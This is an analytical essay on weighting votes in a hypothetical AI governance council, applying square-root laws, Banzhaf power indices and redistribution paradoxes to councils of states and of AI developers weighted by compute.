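Votes in direct proportion to population count people who disagree with their government as if they agreed. Życzkowski and Słomczyński give the example of a union of seven states, one with 49 million people, three with 16 million each and three with 1 million each. A proposal has the support of 25 million people in the largest state, 4 million in each middle-sized state and two-thirds of the people in each small one, which is 39% of the union's population. The largest state and the three small ones vote yes. They win 52 to 48 if votes are proportional to population, but lose 10 to 12 with square-root votes.

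The average margin within a country leads to the same rule. If a million people vote by coin toss, the winning side leads by about 800 votes on average. If 100 million do, the average lead is only ten times as large, about 8,000 votes. The net margin behind a delegate who speaks for the majority therefore grows with the square root of the population.

The law has had little success among governments. Poland proposed square-root votes for the EU Council in 2007, but the member states chose the double majority. According to Słomczyński and Życzkowski, several scientific federations, including the International Genetics Federation, use square-root votes.

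### What if citizens think alike?

Penrose's result assumes that citizens form their opinions independently, with each as likely to say yes as no. *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems* (Grimmett, 2018) shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose each proposal has its own level of appeal, with every level from 0 to 100% equally likely. The chance of a tie among the other voters is then 1/*N*, which in a country of a million voters is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,250. A country's votes would have to be proportional to its population to compensate. If every proposal instead appealed to either a third or two-thirds of the people, ties would almost never happen in a large country.

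The average margin is a better guide in such cases. *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* proves that giving each country votes in proportion to its average margin brings the council's decisions as close as possible to the popular vote, provided that opinions in different countries are independent. The result holds however people within a country influence one another. If all citizens of a country always agreed, the margin would be the whole population, so votes should be proportional to population. *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (2016) concludes that the square-root rule "lacks robustness".

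In *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, Kirsch and Langner (2012) use physicists' models of magnets to represent voters who influence each other. In one such model, each voter is pulled towards the average opinion. Votes proportional to the square root of population remain fair while the pull is weak, but beyond a critical strength, fair votes are proportional to population.

Real elections are closer to the proportional case. The elections that Gelman, Katz and Bafumi studied suggest that a country's votes should grow as the 0.9 power of its number of voters. A country with a hundred times as many voters should then have about 63 times as many votes, compared with ten times as many under Penrose's square-root rule.

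Życzkowski and Słomczyński reply that correlations differ from issue to issue and change over time, so a better model would be hard to build into a permanent rule. Grimmett considers the assumptions too idealised but offers no replacement. The square-root rule is therefore a reasonable default when negotiators know nothing about how people's opinions are correlated, but election evidence suggests it gives large countries too few votes.

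None of this directly justifies taking the square root of compute. The square root comes from the chance of a tie among many people with separate opinions. If Google DeepMind doubles its chips, it doesn't gain voters, so no one's vote matters less and its delegate doesn't fail to represent a larger minority. A council might still use the square root of compute as a practical way to narrow the gap between large and small members, but it would need a different argument.

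### Power in proportion to what is at stake

Barberà and Jackson look for the voting rule that gives citizens the greatest total benefit. They assume that it makes sense to add up different people's gains and losses, that the council learns about these only from the delegates' votes, and that preferences in different countries are independent. It follows that a country's votes should be proportional to the net benefit its people can expect from a proposal when their delegate votes yes.

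If 62% of a country's 100 million people favour a proposal and 38% oppose it, all equally strongly, the net benefit of passing it is the same as if 24 million people favoured it and nobody opposed it. The country's weight is the average of such figures over the proposals its delegate supports. People with more at stake count for more, so a country whose citizens care twice as much should have twice the votes, all else equal.

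A small example shows why this need not mean votes in proportion to population. Three countries have one, one and three citizens. Each citizen votes yes or no by tossing a coin, and each country votes the way most of its citizens did. If countries' votes are proportional to population, the largest country decides everything, and a minority of the five citizens gets its way in 6 of the 32 possible cases. With one vote per country, this happens in only 2 cases. The best weights are 1, 1 and 1.5, which lead to the same decisions as one vote each.

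The best weights also depend on how opinions are correlated within each country. Barberà and Jackson divide each country into blocks of people who always agree, such as farmers or union members, and assume that different blocks have independent opinions. If blocks are the same size everywhere, large countries have more of them, and the best weights for large countries follow the square root of population. If every country has the same number of blocks, the best weights are proportional to population. The voting weights in the EU's Nice Treaty fit the first pattern closely, and those in the draft constitution that followed fit the second exactly. Barberà and Jackson treat the choice between the two patterns as a question for evidence about voters.

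Under the theory, if opponents of a change would lose *g* times as much as its supporters would gain, the change should need *g* ÷ (*g* + 1) of the votes to pass. This threshold is one half when the stakes are equal and three-quarters when opponents have three times as much to lose. This would favour a high threshold for licensing a dangerous training run. If training were allowed by default and the vote were on whether to stop it, the supporters of the change would be the ones with three times as much at stake, and the threshold should be one quarter.

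Compute measures only part of a member's stake in an AI council's decisions. A limit on training would cost countries with many data centres the most, but a catastrophe caused by AI could harm people everywhere. Tying votes to stakes could therefore give large holders of compute more votes when the council divides the costs of a limit, and populous countries more votes when it decides which risks to accept.

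Stakes are hard to measure, and every government would have reason to exaggerate its own. Barberà and Jackson avoid the problem in their block model by counting everyone's preferences equally. A treaty could similarly use public figures that members cannot easily inflate, such as population, though these would measure stakes less precisely.

The rule that produces the greatest total benefit can also distribute it very unequally. In one of Barberà and Jackson's examples, three countries have one, one and five blocks of citizens, and the best rule gives them equal votes. If the largest grows to seven blocks, the best rule lets it decide everything, and people in the other two can expect no benefit from the council's decisions. Someone who cares about equality would reject that result even if the total were higher. The theory also assumes that countries' opinions are independent. After a serious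 AI accident, opinion might shift in every country at once, and the best rule would no longer be a simple weighted vote.

### Enough power for the strongest to join

States can refuse to sign a treaty, and if a council limited AI training without the United States, about three-quarters of the world's compute would be outside its rules. If the United States will join only when membership serves it at least as well as staying out, a workable voting rule has to give it enough power to protect its main interests. This sets a minimum for the strongest members' voting power but does not determine how to divide the rest.

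One objection is that the rule rewards threats, because a country could gain votes by building more data centres and becoming more dangerous outside the treaty. Few people would call that fair. Supporters can answer that if the strongest members reject a rule, it protects nobody, including the weak.

Much depends on how much power the United States would need in order to take part. It accepted a third of the votes in the IMF and one-seventh of the power over ITER's main decisions, but in both it could block the decisions that mattered most. In the four-member council, it would keep a veto even under the double majority, which leaves it with 40% of the power. The need for American participation is therefore a better argument for giving it a veto than for giving it a majority.

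Compute weights also give the most votes to the members the council most needs to regulate. In the council of developers, the regulated companies would have all the votes. They earn money from more powerful models, so they would probably prefer loose limits. The usual reply is that the council could not bind companies that were not members.

This reply is much stronger for states than for companies. No court can make the United States obey a treaty it has not joined, but governments regulate banks and airlines without giving them votes on the rules. AI developers could likewise supply information and expertise to a council of states without having votes. Even if the council needs developers as members, it need not give them a majority of the votes.

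Members could instead lose their vote when the council judges their own conduct. In the four-member council, excluding the United States would leave China with 60% of the remaining votes, so under simple majority China alone would decide whether the United States had broken the rules. The United States would be very unlikely to accept that. The rule would work better in the five-developer council. If Google DeepMind could not vote on its own training run, OpenAI could stop the run with the support of any one other developer, and the three smaller developers could stop it without OpenAI.

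The table shows what each of the five standards would give the two largest holders of compute if all countries voted separately. The population-based figures use 2005 populations.

| Standard | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution, if all compute counts | 75% | 15% |
| Equal power for states | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Equal power for people, with independent opinions | 2.4% | 5.0% |
| Stakes, if everyone has the same stake and each country's people agree | 4.6% | 20.3% |
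| Enough power to join | Probably at least a veto | Possibly a veto |

### The threshold that best matches power to votes

Once negotiators have agreed on fair shares of power, they might simply use these shares as votes. Power would then usually differ from the votes, but the right threshold can bring the two closer together. Słomczyński and Życzkowski (2007), in *From a toy model to the double square root voting system*, give a formula for it, with each member's votes written as a fraction of the total:

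best-matching threshold ≈ ½ × (1 + √(sum of the squared vote shares))

Suppose each member votes by tossing a coin. With many members, the total in favour follows a bell curve centred on half the votes, and its standard deviation is half the square root in the formula. A member decides the outcome when the others' total falls in a range just below the threshold, and the width of that range equals the member's votes. The threshold is one standard deviation above the middle, where the curve is almost straight, so a range twice as wide is almost exactly twice as likely to contain the total. A member with twice the votes therefore has about twice the power.

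In an EU of 27 states with square-root votes, the formula gives a threshold of 61.6%, and the exact best-matching threshold is 61.5%. Grimmett finds that at this threshold every state's share of power is within 0.3% of its share of the votes. But simple majority does nearly as well, with differences of up to 4.5%, and gives each state a better chance of deciding the outcome. Germany's absolute index, for example, is 0.357 under simple majority and 0.211 at the best-matching threshold. Grimmett concludes that the choice should be left to politicians.

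The formula works badly for both example councils. It gives 88.4% for the states and 73.8% for the developers. The table lists the members' power from largest to smallest and the sum of the gaps between their shares of votes and their shares of power.

| Council | Threshold | Shares of power (%) | Total gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | Simple majority | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 50 |
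| Four states | Above 75%, up to 80% | 70, 10, 10, 10 | 20 |
| Four states | 88.4% (formula) | 50, 50, 0, 0 | 70 |
| Five developers | Simple majority | 28.6, 28.6, 14.3, 14.3, 14.3 | 12 |
| Five developers | Above 67%, up to 70% | 27.3, 27.3, 18.2, 18.2, 9.1 | 7 |
| Five developers | 73.8% (formula) | 33.3, 33.3, 20.0, 6.7, 6.7 | 25 |

For the states, the formula gives the United States and China equal power and the others none. This is a worse match than simple majority, which lets the United States decide everything. For the developers, the formula's total gap is about twice as large as simple majority's. Each council has a threshold that matches better than both the formula and simple majority, but finding it requires checking every coalition.

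The formula fails because the vote totals in these councils do not form a bell curve. In the council of states, the United States holds 75% of the vote, so the total in favour can never fall between 25% and 75%, and the possible totals form two separate clusters. Słomczyński and Życzkowski state that the largest vote share must be much smaller than the square root in the formula. For the states, the largest share is 0.75 and the square root is 0.77. For the developers, the figures are 0.30 and 0.48. In the EU example, Germany's share is 0.10 against a square root of 0.23, and the many possible coalitions of 27 states produce totals that approximate a bell curve.

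With only five developers, a small change in the threshold can also matter a lot. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have exactly 74% of the votes, so they can pass a proposal at 73.8% but not at 75%. If negotiators rounded the formula's result up to 75%, each developer's share of power would be the same as it is under simple majority.

### Working backwards from power to votes

Negotiators could also adjust the votes and the threshold until each member has the intended voting power. Mathematicians call this the inverse problem. Alon and Edelman note in *The inverse Banzhaf problem* that some counties in New York solve it again after every census.

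Members' votes can have any weight, but many sets of weights produce the same winning coalitions, so a small council has few distinct voting rules to choose from. *On the inverse power index problem* (Kurz, 2012) lists only 25 weighted voting rules for four members and 117 for five, treating members as interchangeable. With nine members there are almost a billion.

None of the 25 rules gives the four states 75%, 15%, 5% and 5% of the power. The closest gives them 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. Their compute shares already produce that distribution at a threshold of 80%, so no other set of votes could come closer.

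Some distributions of power cannot be approximated by any voting rule, however many members the body has. Suppose a treaty aimed to give the United States 75% of the power, China 25% and everyone else none. Alon and Edelman prove that no rule can come close to this. If all the other members together have at most 1% of the power, the votes of the United States and China almost always settle the outcome. The rule could be changed in the few remaining cases so that the others have no power, and this would hardly affect the power of the two large members. But two members can divide power in only three ways: all to one, all to the other, or half each. The original division must therefore be very close to one of these, with a total gap of less than 6.25 percentage points.

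The 75–25 split lies halfway between full control for the United States and equal power. With two members, the closest possible voting rule differs from this split by a total of 50 points, and with three or four members by 40. In Kurz's calculations for weighted voting with up to 16 members, the gap is never below about 38 points. Kurz (2014), in *The inverse problem for power distributions in committees*, proves that the gap must be at least 12.5 points for any number of members.

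A treaty can therefore give the United States and China equal power, let one of them decide nearly everything, or give other members a substantial share. It cannot give the United States three times as much power as China while leaving everyone else with almost none.

The inverse problem is also hard to solve for large bodies. *On the Complexity of the Inverse Semivalue Problem for Weighted Voting Games* (2018) proves that finding an exact solution is intractable in general, for both the Banzhaf and the Shapley–Shubik index. However, approximate methods often work well, and a council of four or five members can check every possible voting rule.

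Alon and Edelman also describe how to reach almost any division of power between countries by giving each country many delegates. If the United States had 75 delegates and China had 25, and each delegate had one vote, the American delegates would together hold 75% of the power and the Chinese delegates 25%. But this works only if the delegates vote independently and not on instructions from their governments.

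## What happens to influence as compute shares change?

In May 2026 Epoch AI considered a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, to show how soon the two companies could absorb most of the world's AI chips. Applying this scenario to the five-developer council shows how unequal growth would shift voting power.

### Five years of unequal growth

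Suppose Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI triple their compute each year, the same rate as total world compute, and the council updates its votes as compute changes. Each cell in the table gives a developer's share of the votes, followed by its normalised Banzhaf index under simple majority.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 27%, 28.6% | 17%, 14.3% | 30%, 28.6% | 16%, 14.3% | 10%, 14.3% |
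| 1 | 31%, 38.5% | 20%, 23.1% | 26%, 23.1% | 14%, 7.7% | 9%, 7.7% |
| 2 | 36%, 38.5% | 23%, 23.1% | 22%, 23.1% | 12%, 7.7% | 7%, 7.7% |
| 3 | 40%, 38.5% | 25%, 23.1% | 19%, 23.1% | 10%, 7.7% | 6%, 7.7% |
| 4 | 44%, 50.0% | 28%, 16.7% | 15%, 16.7% | 8%, 16.7% | 5%, 0% |
| 5 | 47%, 63.6% | 30%, 9.1% | 12%, 9.1% | 7%, 9.1% | 4%, 9.1% |

OpenAI and Anthropic gain votes every year, but voting power changes in jumps. No member's power changes between years one and three, even though OpenAI's share of the votes grows by more than eight percentage points. Anthropic's power rises in the first year and later falls. In year five, it has 30% of the votes but no more power than xAI, which has 4%.

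A jump happens when a coalition's votes pass one half. The members outside that coalition could outvote it until then, and afterwards they can't.

| Time of the jump | Lead of OpenAI and Anthropic over the others' growth | Coalition that starts to win | Coalition that stops winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 months | 1.27 times | OpenAI and Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI |
| Just over 3 years | 2.4 times | OpenAI and Meta | Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI |
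| About 4½ years | 3.6 times | OpenAI and xAI | Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta |
| Just under 6 years | 5.6 times | OpenAI alone | The other four |

The first jump helps Anthropic because OpenAI can now win with Anthropic as its only partner. The next two jumps give OpenAI other partners to choose from, so it needs Anthropic less. In year four, xAI has no power because it is the only member still too small to give OpenAI a majority, and no other coalition needs its votes. By year five, OpenAI can win with any one other member, and the other four can win without OpenAI only if they all agree.

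The dates of the jumps depend only on how much faster OpenAI and Anthropic grow than the others. If they grew 10% faster each year instead of 33%, the first jump would come after about two and a half years and the last after about 18.

Newer figures suggest that a different developer would lead. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the world's computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If the two developers' compute grew as fast as their spending, and the other three kept pace with the world, the shares of power after one year would be the same as in the example. But after two years Anthropic would have the most votes and 38.5% of the power, and after a little over four years it would have a majority.

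Compute is probably growing faster than spending, since Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. With this adjustment, Anthropic would reach its majority after a little over three years.

None of these rates is likely to last. In the original example, they would give the five developers about 96% of the world's working AI compute by year five and more than 100% by year six. OpenAI's plans also imply a slowdown. It told investors in April that it wanted 30 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, according to 龙 in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*. That is about 16 times its capacity at the end of 2025, so its capacity would roughly double each year at most, after tripling in both 2024 and 2025. If the other developers slowed down too, the jumps could still happen in the same order, but they would come later.

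### Gaining votes and losing power

Anthropic's votes rise from 25% to 30% between years three and five, while its power falls by more than half. Such reversals are known as the paradox of redistribution. Fischer and Schotter (1978), in *The inevitability of the "paradox of redistribution"*, give a three-member example in which a proposal needs more than 70% of the votes:

- With votes of 50%, 25% and 25%, the largest member can win with either of the others. It has 60% of the power by the normalised Banzhaf index.
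- With votes of 55%, 35% and 10%, the largest member and the smallest have only 65% together. The largest now needs the second member for every decision, so those two have 50% of the power each.

The largest member's share of the votes has risen by five percentage points, but its share of power has fallen by ten. Its absolute power index also falls, from 3/4 to 1/2, so the drop in its share isn't only an effect of dividing by a different total.

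Fischer and Schotter prove that under simple majority, votes in any body with at least four members can be redistributed so that a member has fewer votes but more power. The smallest member is the easiest to help. If two members have 48.5% each, a third has 2% and a fourth has 1%, the third has a third of the power, because either large member can form a majority with it.

Under simple majority, the paradox appeared in about 6% of pairs of randomly chosen vote distributions with three members and about 30% with six. But the two distributions in each pair were unrelated, whereas compute shares usually change gradually, so an annual update would probably produce fewer reversals.

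They also mention a reform of the IMF's votes in which 38 countries lost votes but gained power by the Banzhaf index. The IMF raised its voting threshold from 80% to 85% at the same time, which weakens this example as evidence for the paradox. They show that the paradox can occur without a change in threshold, but not that it would have occurred for those 38 countries.

### How a newcomer can help an old member

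Luxembourg's voting power rose in 1973 when three countries joined the European Economic Community, although its share of the votes fell. *Power and size* (Brams and Affuso, 1976) calls this the paradox of new members and identifies real cases in the US Electoral College and the European Community's Council of Ministers.

If Anthropic and xAI merge in the five-developer council, Google DeepMind has 30 votes, OpenAI and the merged company 27 each, and Meta 16. The three largest then each have a third of the power, and Meta has none. If a newcomer then joins with a tenth as much compute as the four members combined, it gets 10 votes and the total rises to 110.

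A majority now takes more than 55 votes. OpenAI and the merged company have only 54 together, so they also need Meta or the newcomer. Google DeepMind can still win with either OpenAI or the merged company, and can now also win with Meta and the newcomer together. Google DeepMind's power rises from 33.3% to 38.5% and Meta's from zero to 7.7%, although both have a smaller share of the votes than before. OpenAI and the merged company fall to 23.1% each, so they would have a reason to keep the newcomer out even if admitting it would improve safety.

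Karos's *A note on monotonic power indices, smaller coalitions and new members* shows that the paradox can arise in every body where a split can leave both sides short of the threshold. The five-developer council is one such body when the threshold is two-thirds, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI don't have two-thirds of the votes together, and neither do the other three.

The paradox might still be an artifact of the indices. *The Paradox of New Members in the EU Council of Ministers* (Montero, 2010) tests this with a model of bargaining between members. The model predicts the paradox for past EU enlargements. In the model, a majority of members would have favoured admitting Greece in 1981 even if they had to share a fixed budget with it. This theoretical result doesn't show that members admitted Greece for that reason.

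### Frozen weights or automatic updates

A treaty could avoid these jumps by freezing the weights, but vote shares would then drift from compute shares. In year five of the growth example, Google DeepMind would still have 30% of the votes with only 12% of the compute. Together with Meta and xAI, it could pass limits on training over the objections of OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have 77% of the five developers' compute but only 44% of the votes.

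OpenAI and Anthropic might then leave, or threaten to. *Voting chances instead of voting weights* (Di Giannatale and Passarelli, 2012) studies unions whose members' political power doesn't match their economic power, and finds that the resulting distortions are milder if members can leave easily. A credible threat to leave would presumably make the other members more careful. But if members could easily leave an AI council, they could also more easily escape limits on training.

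Frozen weights are hard to unfreeze because the members they favour can vote to keep them. In the first three years, OpenAI and Anthropic would both gain power from an update, but together they hold only 44% of the frozen votes. By year five, an update would raise Anthropic's share of the votes from 17% to 30% but lower its chance of deciding the outcome from one in four to one in eight. Only OpenAI would gain, so members with a reason to refuse the update would hold 73% of the votes. The US veto over IMF quotas protects an old share in a similar way. Intelsat's founders, by contrast, promised in advance to renegotiate.

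Automatic updating removes the need for such a vote. It also gives every member a reason to have more compute on the day of the count.

### The price of a vote

One way to measure this incentive is to divide the power a member would gain by the compute it would have to add:

power gained per unit of compute = increase in absolute Banzhaf index ÷ compute added

By the estimates used for the council's weights, the five developers together had about 6.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A data centre that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and cost $35 billion to build, according to Epoch AI. That is about $50,000 per H100-equivalent. The table uses this price for the compute Anthropic adds and assumes that the other four developers add none.

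| Total compute Anthropic has added (H100-equivalents) | Coalition that starts to win | Anthropic's chance of deciding the outcome | Cost of this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 25% | |
| Just over 380,000 | Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 37.5% | $19 billion |
| Just over 760,000 | Anthropic and OpenAI | 50% | $19 billion |
| Just over 880,000 | Anthropic, Meta and xAI | 62.5% | $6 billion |
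| Just over 2.1 million | Anthropic and Meta | 75% | $63 billion |
| Just over 2.9 million | Anthropic and xAI | 87.5% | $38 billion |
| Just over 4.2 million | Anthropic alone | 100% | $63 billion |

Every step adds 12.5 percentage points because it turns one losing coalition that includes Anthropic into a winning one. But the cost per point ranges from about $500 million to $5 billion.

The incentive to add compute is strongest just below a step in voting power. If Anthropic were only 10,000 H100-equivalents short of the first step, it could gain 12.5 points of voting power for about $500 million, or $40 million a point. After that, its next several hundred thousand H100-equivalents would add no voting power.

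OpenAI would lose power at the first step, but could reverse the loss by adding slightly more compute than Anthropic's margin over the line. Anthropic could then add a little more. Two developers near a line could keep adding compute to regain power, even though each purchase would make little difference to what they could build.

### Would anyone build for the votes?

Developers already have strong commercial reasons to acquire chips. According to *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and it expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure. The $19 billion for the first step would be about 2% of that spending. Anthropic would probably pass several of the steps just by serving its customers, unless its competitors grew as fast.

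Votes could still justify a purchase that would otherwise be only slightly unprofitable. If a decision is worth *V* dollars to Anthropic, an extra 12.5% chance of deciding it is worth *V* ÷ 8. Paying $19 billion for votes alone would therefore make sense only if the decisions at stake were worth about $150 billion. Paying $500 million would make sense if they were worth $4 billion, which is about what Anthropic would lose, at its current revenue rate, from a rule that cut its revenue by 6% for a year. These estimates treat the other members' votes as coin tosses and leave out what the chips earn, which would make the votes cheaper.

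Buying chips only for votes would strain a company with Anthropic's finances. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that compute costs came to 58% of its revenue in the same quarter, and Rubio-Licht puts its net loss at $23.3 billion. However, Hutcheson (2026) argues in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. 龙 lists other obstacles, including grid connections, government permits and shortages of parts. A developer that already buys every chip it can get could not buy more to gain votes.

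Votes seem more likely to affect when developers add or retire compute than how much they have in total. A developer might hurry an installation, postpone retiring old chips or sign a short lease before the annual count. These steps would cost far less than a new data centre and could still move the developer past a threshold for more votes.

For states, the incentive can disappear. Even if the United States added no compute, China, the EU and the rest of the world would gain no power under simple majority unless they tripled their combined compute to match the American total. At the end of 2025, that meant about 10 million more H100-equivalents, or roughly $500 billion at the same price.

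### When one member passes half

The United States already holds more than half the votes in the four-member council. In the growth example, OpenAI passes half once it and Anthropic have outgrown the other three developers by a factor of 5.6. Because the two grow equally fast and Anthropic started with fewer votes, OpenAI's share would approach 61% and Anthropic's 39%, leaving Anthropic with no power under simple majority. At the newer growth rates, Anthropic would instead gain a lasting majority.

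Once the largest member had enough votes to decide alone, updates would change members' vote counts but not who could decide anything. The paradox of redistribution would also stop applying to that member because, as Fischer and Schotter note, a dictator can't lose power by gaining votes.

A lasting majority also makes the voting rule much harder to change. If the treaty leaves amendments to a weighted vote, a member with more than half of the votes can block any amendment that would end its majority. In year five of the example, the other four developers still have 53% of the votes and could amend the treaty by simple majority if they all agreed. If amendments needed two-thirds, OpenAI could block them once it had more than a third of the votes, which happens during the second year.

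Frozen weights would preserve the other members' voting power, but the largest member could still leave. If OpenAI left the council after its share of the five developers' compute passed half, any limits the remaining four agreed on would cover less than half of that compute.

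## Which voting rules keep influence fair as shares change?

Votes that follow compute can eventually give one member control of every decision, while frozen votes give fast-growing members a reason to leave. Negotiators looking for something in between could put each rule through four tests:

- No member decides alone.
- No member is powerless.
- A small change in a member's compute share causes only a small change in its power.
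- The strongest members still have reason to stay.

A list of the winning coalitions is enough to check the first two. The absolute Banzhaf index, a member's chance of deciding the outcome, is the best measure for the third. The last depends on more than votes, but one useful sign is how much of the compute can belong to members who oppose a proposal that still passes. If members with a quarter of the compute can impose limits on a member with three-quarters, that member has a strong reason to leave.

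### Where the tests conflict

Under simple majority, one side always wins unless there is a tie. So if the United States can't decide alone in the four-member council, the other three members can outvote it when they agree, even though they have only 25% of the compute. Avoiding both outcomes requires letting some votes end without a decision, which makes the council less able to act. For example, the United States could have a veto but not enough votes to pass proposals alone.

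No fixed voting rule can make power change gradually. *Are weighted games sufficiently good for binary voting?* (Kurz, 2020) counts the distributions of Banzhaf power that weighted voting can produce when members are ranked from strongest to weakest. There are only 12 for four members and 57 for five, so power has to jump when it changes, as it does in the growth example.

The smallest jump comes when a single coalition starts or stops winning. Every member then gains or loses one swing, which changes its chance of deciding the outcome by 12.5 percentage points in a council of four and 6.25 points in a council of five. Under simple majority, one coalition starts to win just as the opposing one stops, so the jump is twice as large. More elaborate rules don't solve the problem because, as Kurz notes, with up to five members any rule that consistently ranks the members is equivalent to some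 set of weights and a threshold.

### Caps

A cap limits the largest member's votes and gives the excess to the others. With a 40% cap and the excess shared in proportion to compute, the four states would have 40%, 36%, 12% and 12% of the votes. Under a simple majority rule, the United States could win with any one partner, and the other three could win without it if they all voted together, so the United States would have 50% of the power and each of the others 16.7%. Sharing the excess equally, as Intelsat did, would give China fewer votes but would not change any state's power.

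A small change in the cap can have a large effect on power. Lowering it by three points, to 37%, would cut the American share of power from 50% to 33%. The lower cap would at first raise China to 37.8% of the votes, so the council would have to cap China as well. The United States and China would then have 37% each, and the EU and the rest of the world 13% each.

The cap's main weakness is that the United States could lose a vote to members with a third as much compute. Raising the threshold to just over 60% would fix this, because the other three members have exactly 60% of the capped votes. The United States would have a veto and half the power, China 30%, and the other two 10% each. But at a two-thirds threshold, the United States, the EU and the rest of the world would fall short with 64% of the votes, so every decision would need both the United States and China, and the two smaller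 members would be powerless.

### Minimum votes and compressed weights

Some organisations divide part of the votes equally and the rest by size. If *b* is the fraction divided equally among *n* members, then:

member's share of the votes = *b* ÷ *n* + (1 − *b*) × compute share

In the IMF, these basic votes are about 5% of the total. The same proportion would lower the American share in the four-member council from 75% to 72.5%, so the United States could still outvote the other three members. They could outvote it only if basic votes made up more than half of the total. The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, part of the World Bank, adds enough votes to give developing and developed countries equal totals, according to Forethought.

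Giving a member more votes can reduce its power. In year five of the growth example, where OpenAI and Anthropic outgrow the other developers, xAI has 4.1% of the votes and 9.1% of the power. If the council divided 20% of the votes equally among its members, xAI would have 7.3% of the votes and no power. OpenAI would have 41.7% of the votes, so it could win with any partner except xAI, and no other coalition would need xAI to win.

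Compression instead raises each share to a power below 1 and rescales the results to 100%. The IMF's quota formula uses an exponent of 0.95, which would lower the American share in the four-member council only to 73%. Taking square roots (an exponent of 0.5) would lower it to 50.9%, but the United States would still decide every vote.

The result changes if the rest of the world sits as several members. With two members of 2.5% each, the United States would have 48.3% of the square-root votes and would need a partner. The weakness of compression is that members can gain votes by splitting. A member that divides into four equal parts doubles its votes before rescaling.

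Weighting votes by the square root of compute would also give the five developers equal power at the start, because no two of them would have a majority and any three would. xAI would have as much power as Google DeepMind with a third as much compute.

### Slower updates

Averaging each member's compute share over three annual counts would delay the jumps in the growth example by about a year without making them smaller. It would, however, make temporary increases in compute timed to a count less effective. For example, a chip lease that covered only one of the three counts would have a third of the effect on votes.

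The council should average each member's share of total compute, rather than its amount of compute. If every member's compute tripled each year, the latest year's compute would make up 69% of the three-year total, so averaging amounts would do little to smooth the votes.

The council could instead limit yearly change by moving all members towards their new shares by the same fraction, so that nobody's votes changed by more than two percentage points a year. In the growth example, OpenAI and Anthropic would together pass half of the votes in year two, with 50.5%. Each company's chance of deciding the outcome would rise by 12.5 points, although neither's share of the votes had changed by more than two points. By year five, OpenAI would have 37% of the votes and 47% of the compute.

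Intelsat slowed changes in its Board's membership. According to *Article IX*, the Japanese space agency JAXA's copy of the relevant treaty text, members reset the minimum share for a seat every year to keep the Board at about 20 Governors. A member whose share fell between reviews kept its seat until the next one, but could then lose it over a small difference in share.

### Thresholds that follow the weights

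The council could also recalculate the threshold whenever the weights changed. The formula for the best-matching threshold uses the sum of the squared vote shares. Słomczyński and Życzkowski also give a simpler version that needs only the number of members, *n*:

threshold = ½ × (1 + 1 ÷ √*n*)

This rule has been suggested for companies whose shareholdings change often. With four members, it sets the threshold at 75%, which happens to equal the United States' share of the votes. A proposal must exceed the threshold, so the United States would need a partner if it held exactly 75% of the votes, but could pass proposals alone with 75.1%.

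If the five developers used the version based on their weights, the threshold would rise from 73.8% to 78.8% over five years. xAI would be powerless in year four, and at most 7 of the 32 possible coalitions could win in any year.

The method works much better in large bodies. Petróczy tested thresholds for the IMF's Board of Governors, which has 191 members, and found that 58% or 59% best matched power to votes. At 58%, the United States has 16.5% of the votes and 16.9% of the power. Its power would be 23.3% under simple majority and 2.9% at an 85% threshold. But only 26% of possible coalitions can win at 58%, compared with about half under simple majority.

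### Double majorities

A double majority of more than half the votes and more than half the members passes the first two tests whatever the shares are. Nobody can win alone. Nobody with any votes is powerless either, because each member is decisive in at least one coalition:

1. Take any member and add the others with the most votes until the group includes just over half of the members.
2. The added members are at least half of the others, and the ones with the most votes, so they have at least half of the others' votes.
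3. With the first member's own votes, the group has more than half of the total and wins.
4. If the first member left, the group would have too few members and would lose.

A member with at least half of the compute also can't be outvoted, because the others don't have enough votes. In the five-developer council, the jumps in power are only 6.25 points, because a coalition can stop winning without the opposing coalition starting to win.

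The drawback for the states is that China might refuse to join, because it would have no veto and no more power than the EU. If every decision needed the United States, China and one other member, both large states would have a veto and every member would have some power, but only 3 of the 16 possible coalitions could pass a decision.

### Fixed dates for renegotiation

A treaty could freeze the votes and set a date for new talks, but members might still not agree on a change. The IMF must review its quotas at least every five years, and its current formula dates from 2008 (IMF, 2026). By April 2026 the United States had still not ratified the quota increase that governments agreed to in 2023 (Bretton Woods Project, *IMFC Chair's summary analysis Spring Meetings 2026*, 2026). The next review cannot finish until the US Congress approves the money for that increase.

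The World Bank's review of its members' shares ended the same month without change, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Spring Meetings 2026 wrap up* (2026). A document for the meeting found too little support for issuing new shares, and the next review is due in 2030.

A deadline would be stronger if missing it had consequences. The treaty could make votes follow compute automatically unless members agreed on something else by the deadline. Members that benefited from the frozen votes would then have to negotiate to keep any of their advantage.

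### How the rules handle five years of growth

The table applies these rules to the five-developer council, with annual counts and the growth rates from the earlier example. All but the last two rules use a simple majority. The second column assumes growth continues at the same rates, which is unlikely for so long. The third column covers years one to five. Jumps are changes, in percentage points, in a developer's chance of deciding the outcome over the same period. The last column gives the largest share of compute the losing side could have in any year up to year five.

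| Rule | First year OpenAI decides alone | Powerless developers | Jumps in power | Most compute outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes equal to compute shares | 6 | xAI in year 4 | Three of 12.5 | Just under 50% |
| Frozen votes | Never | None | None | 77% |
| 40% cap, excess shared in proportion | Never | None | One of 12.5 | 54% |
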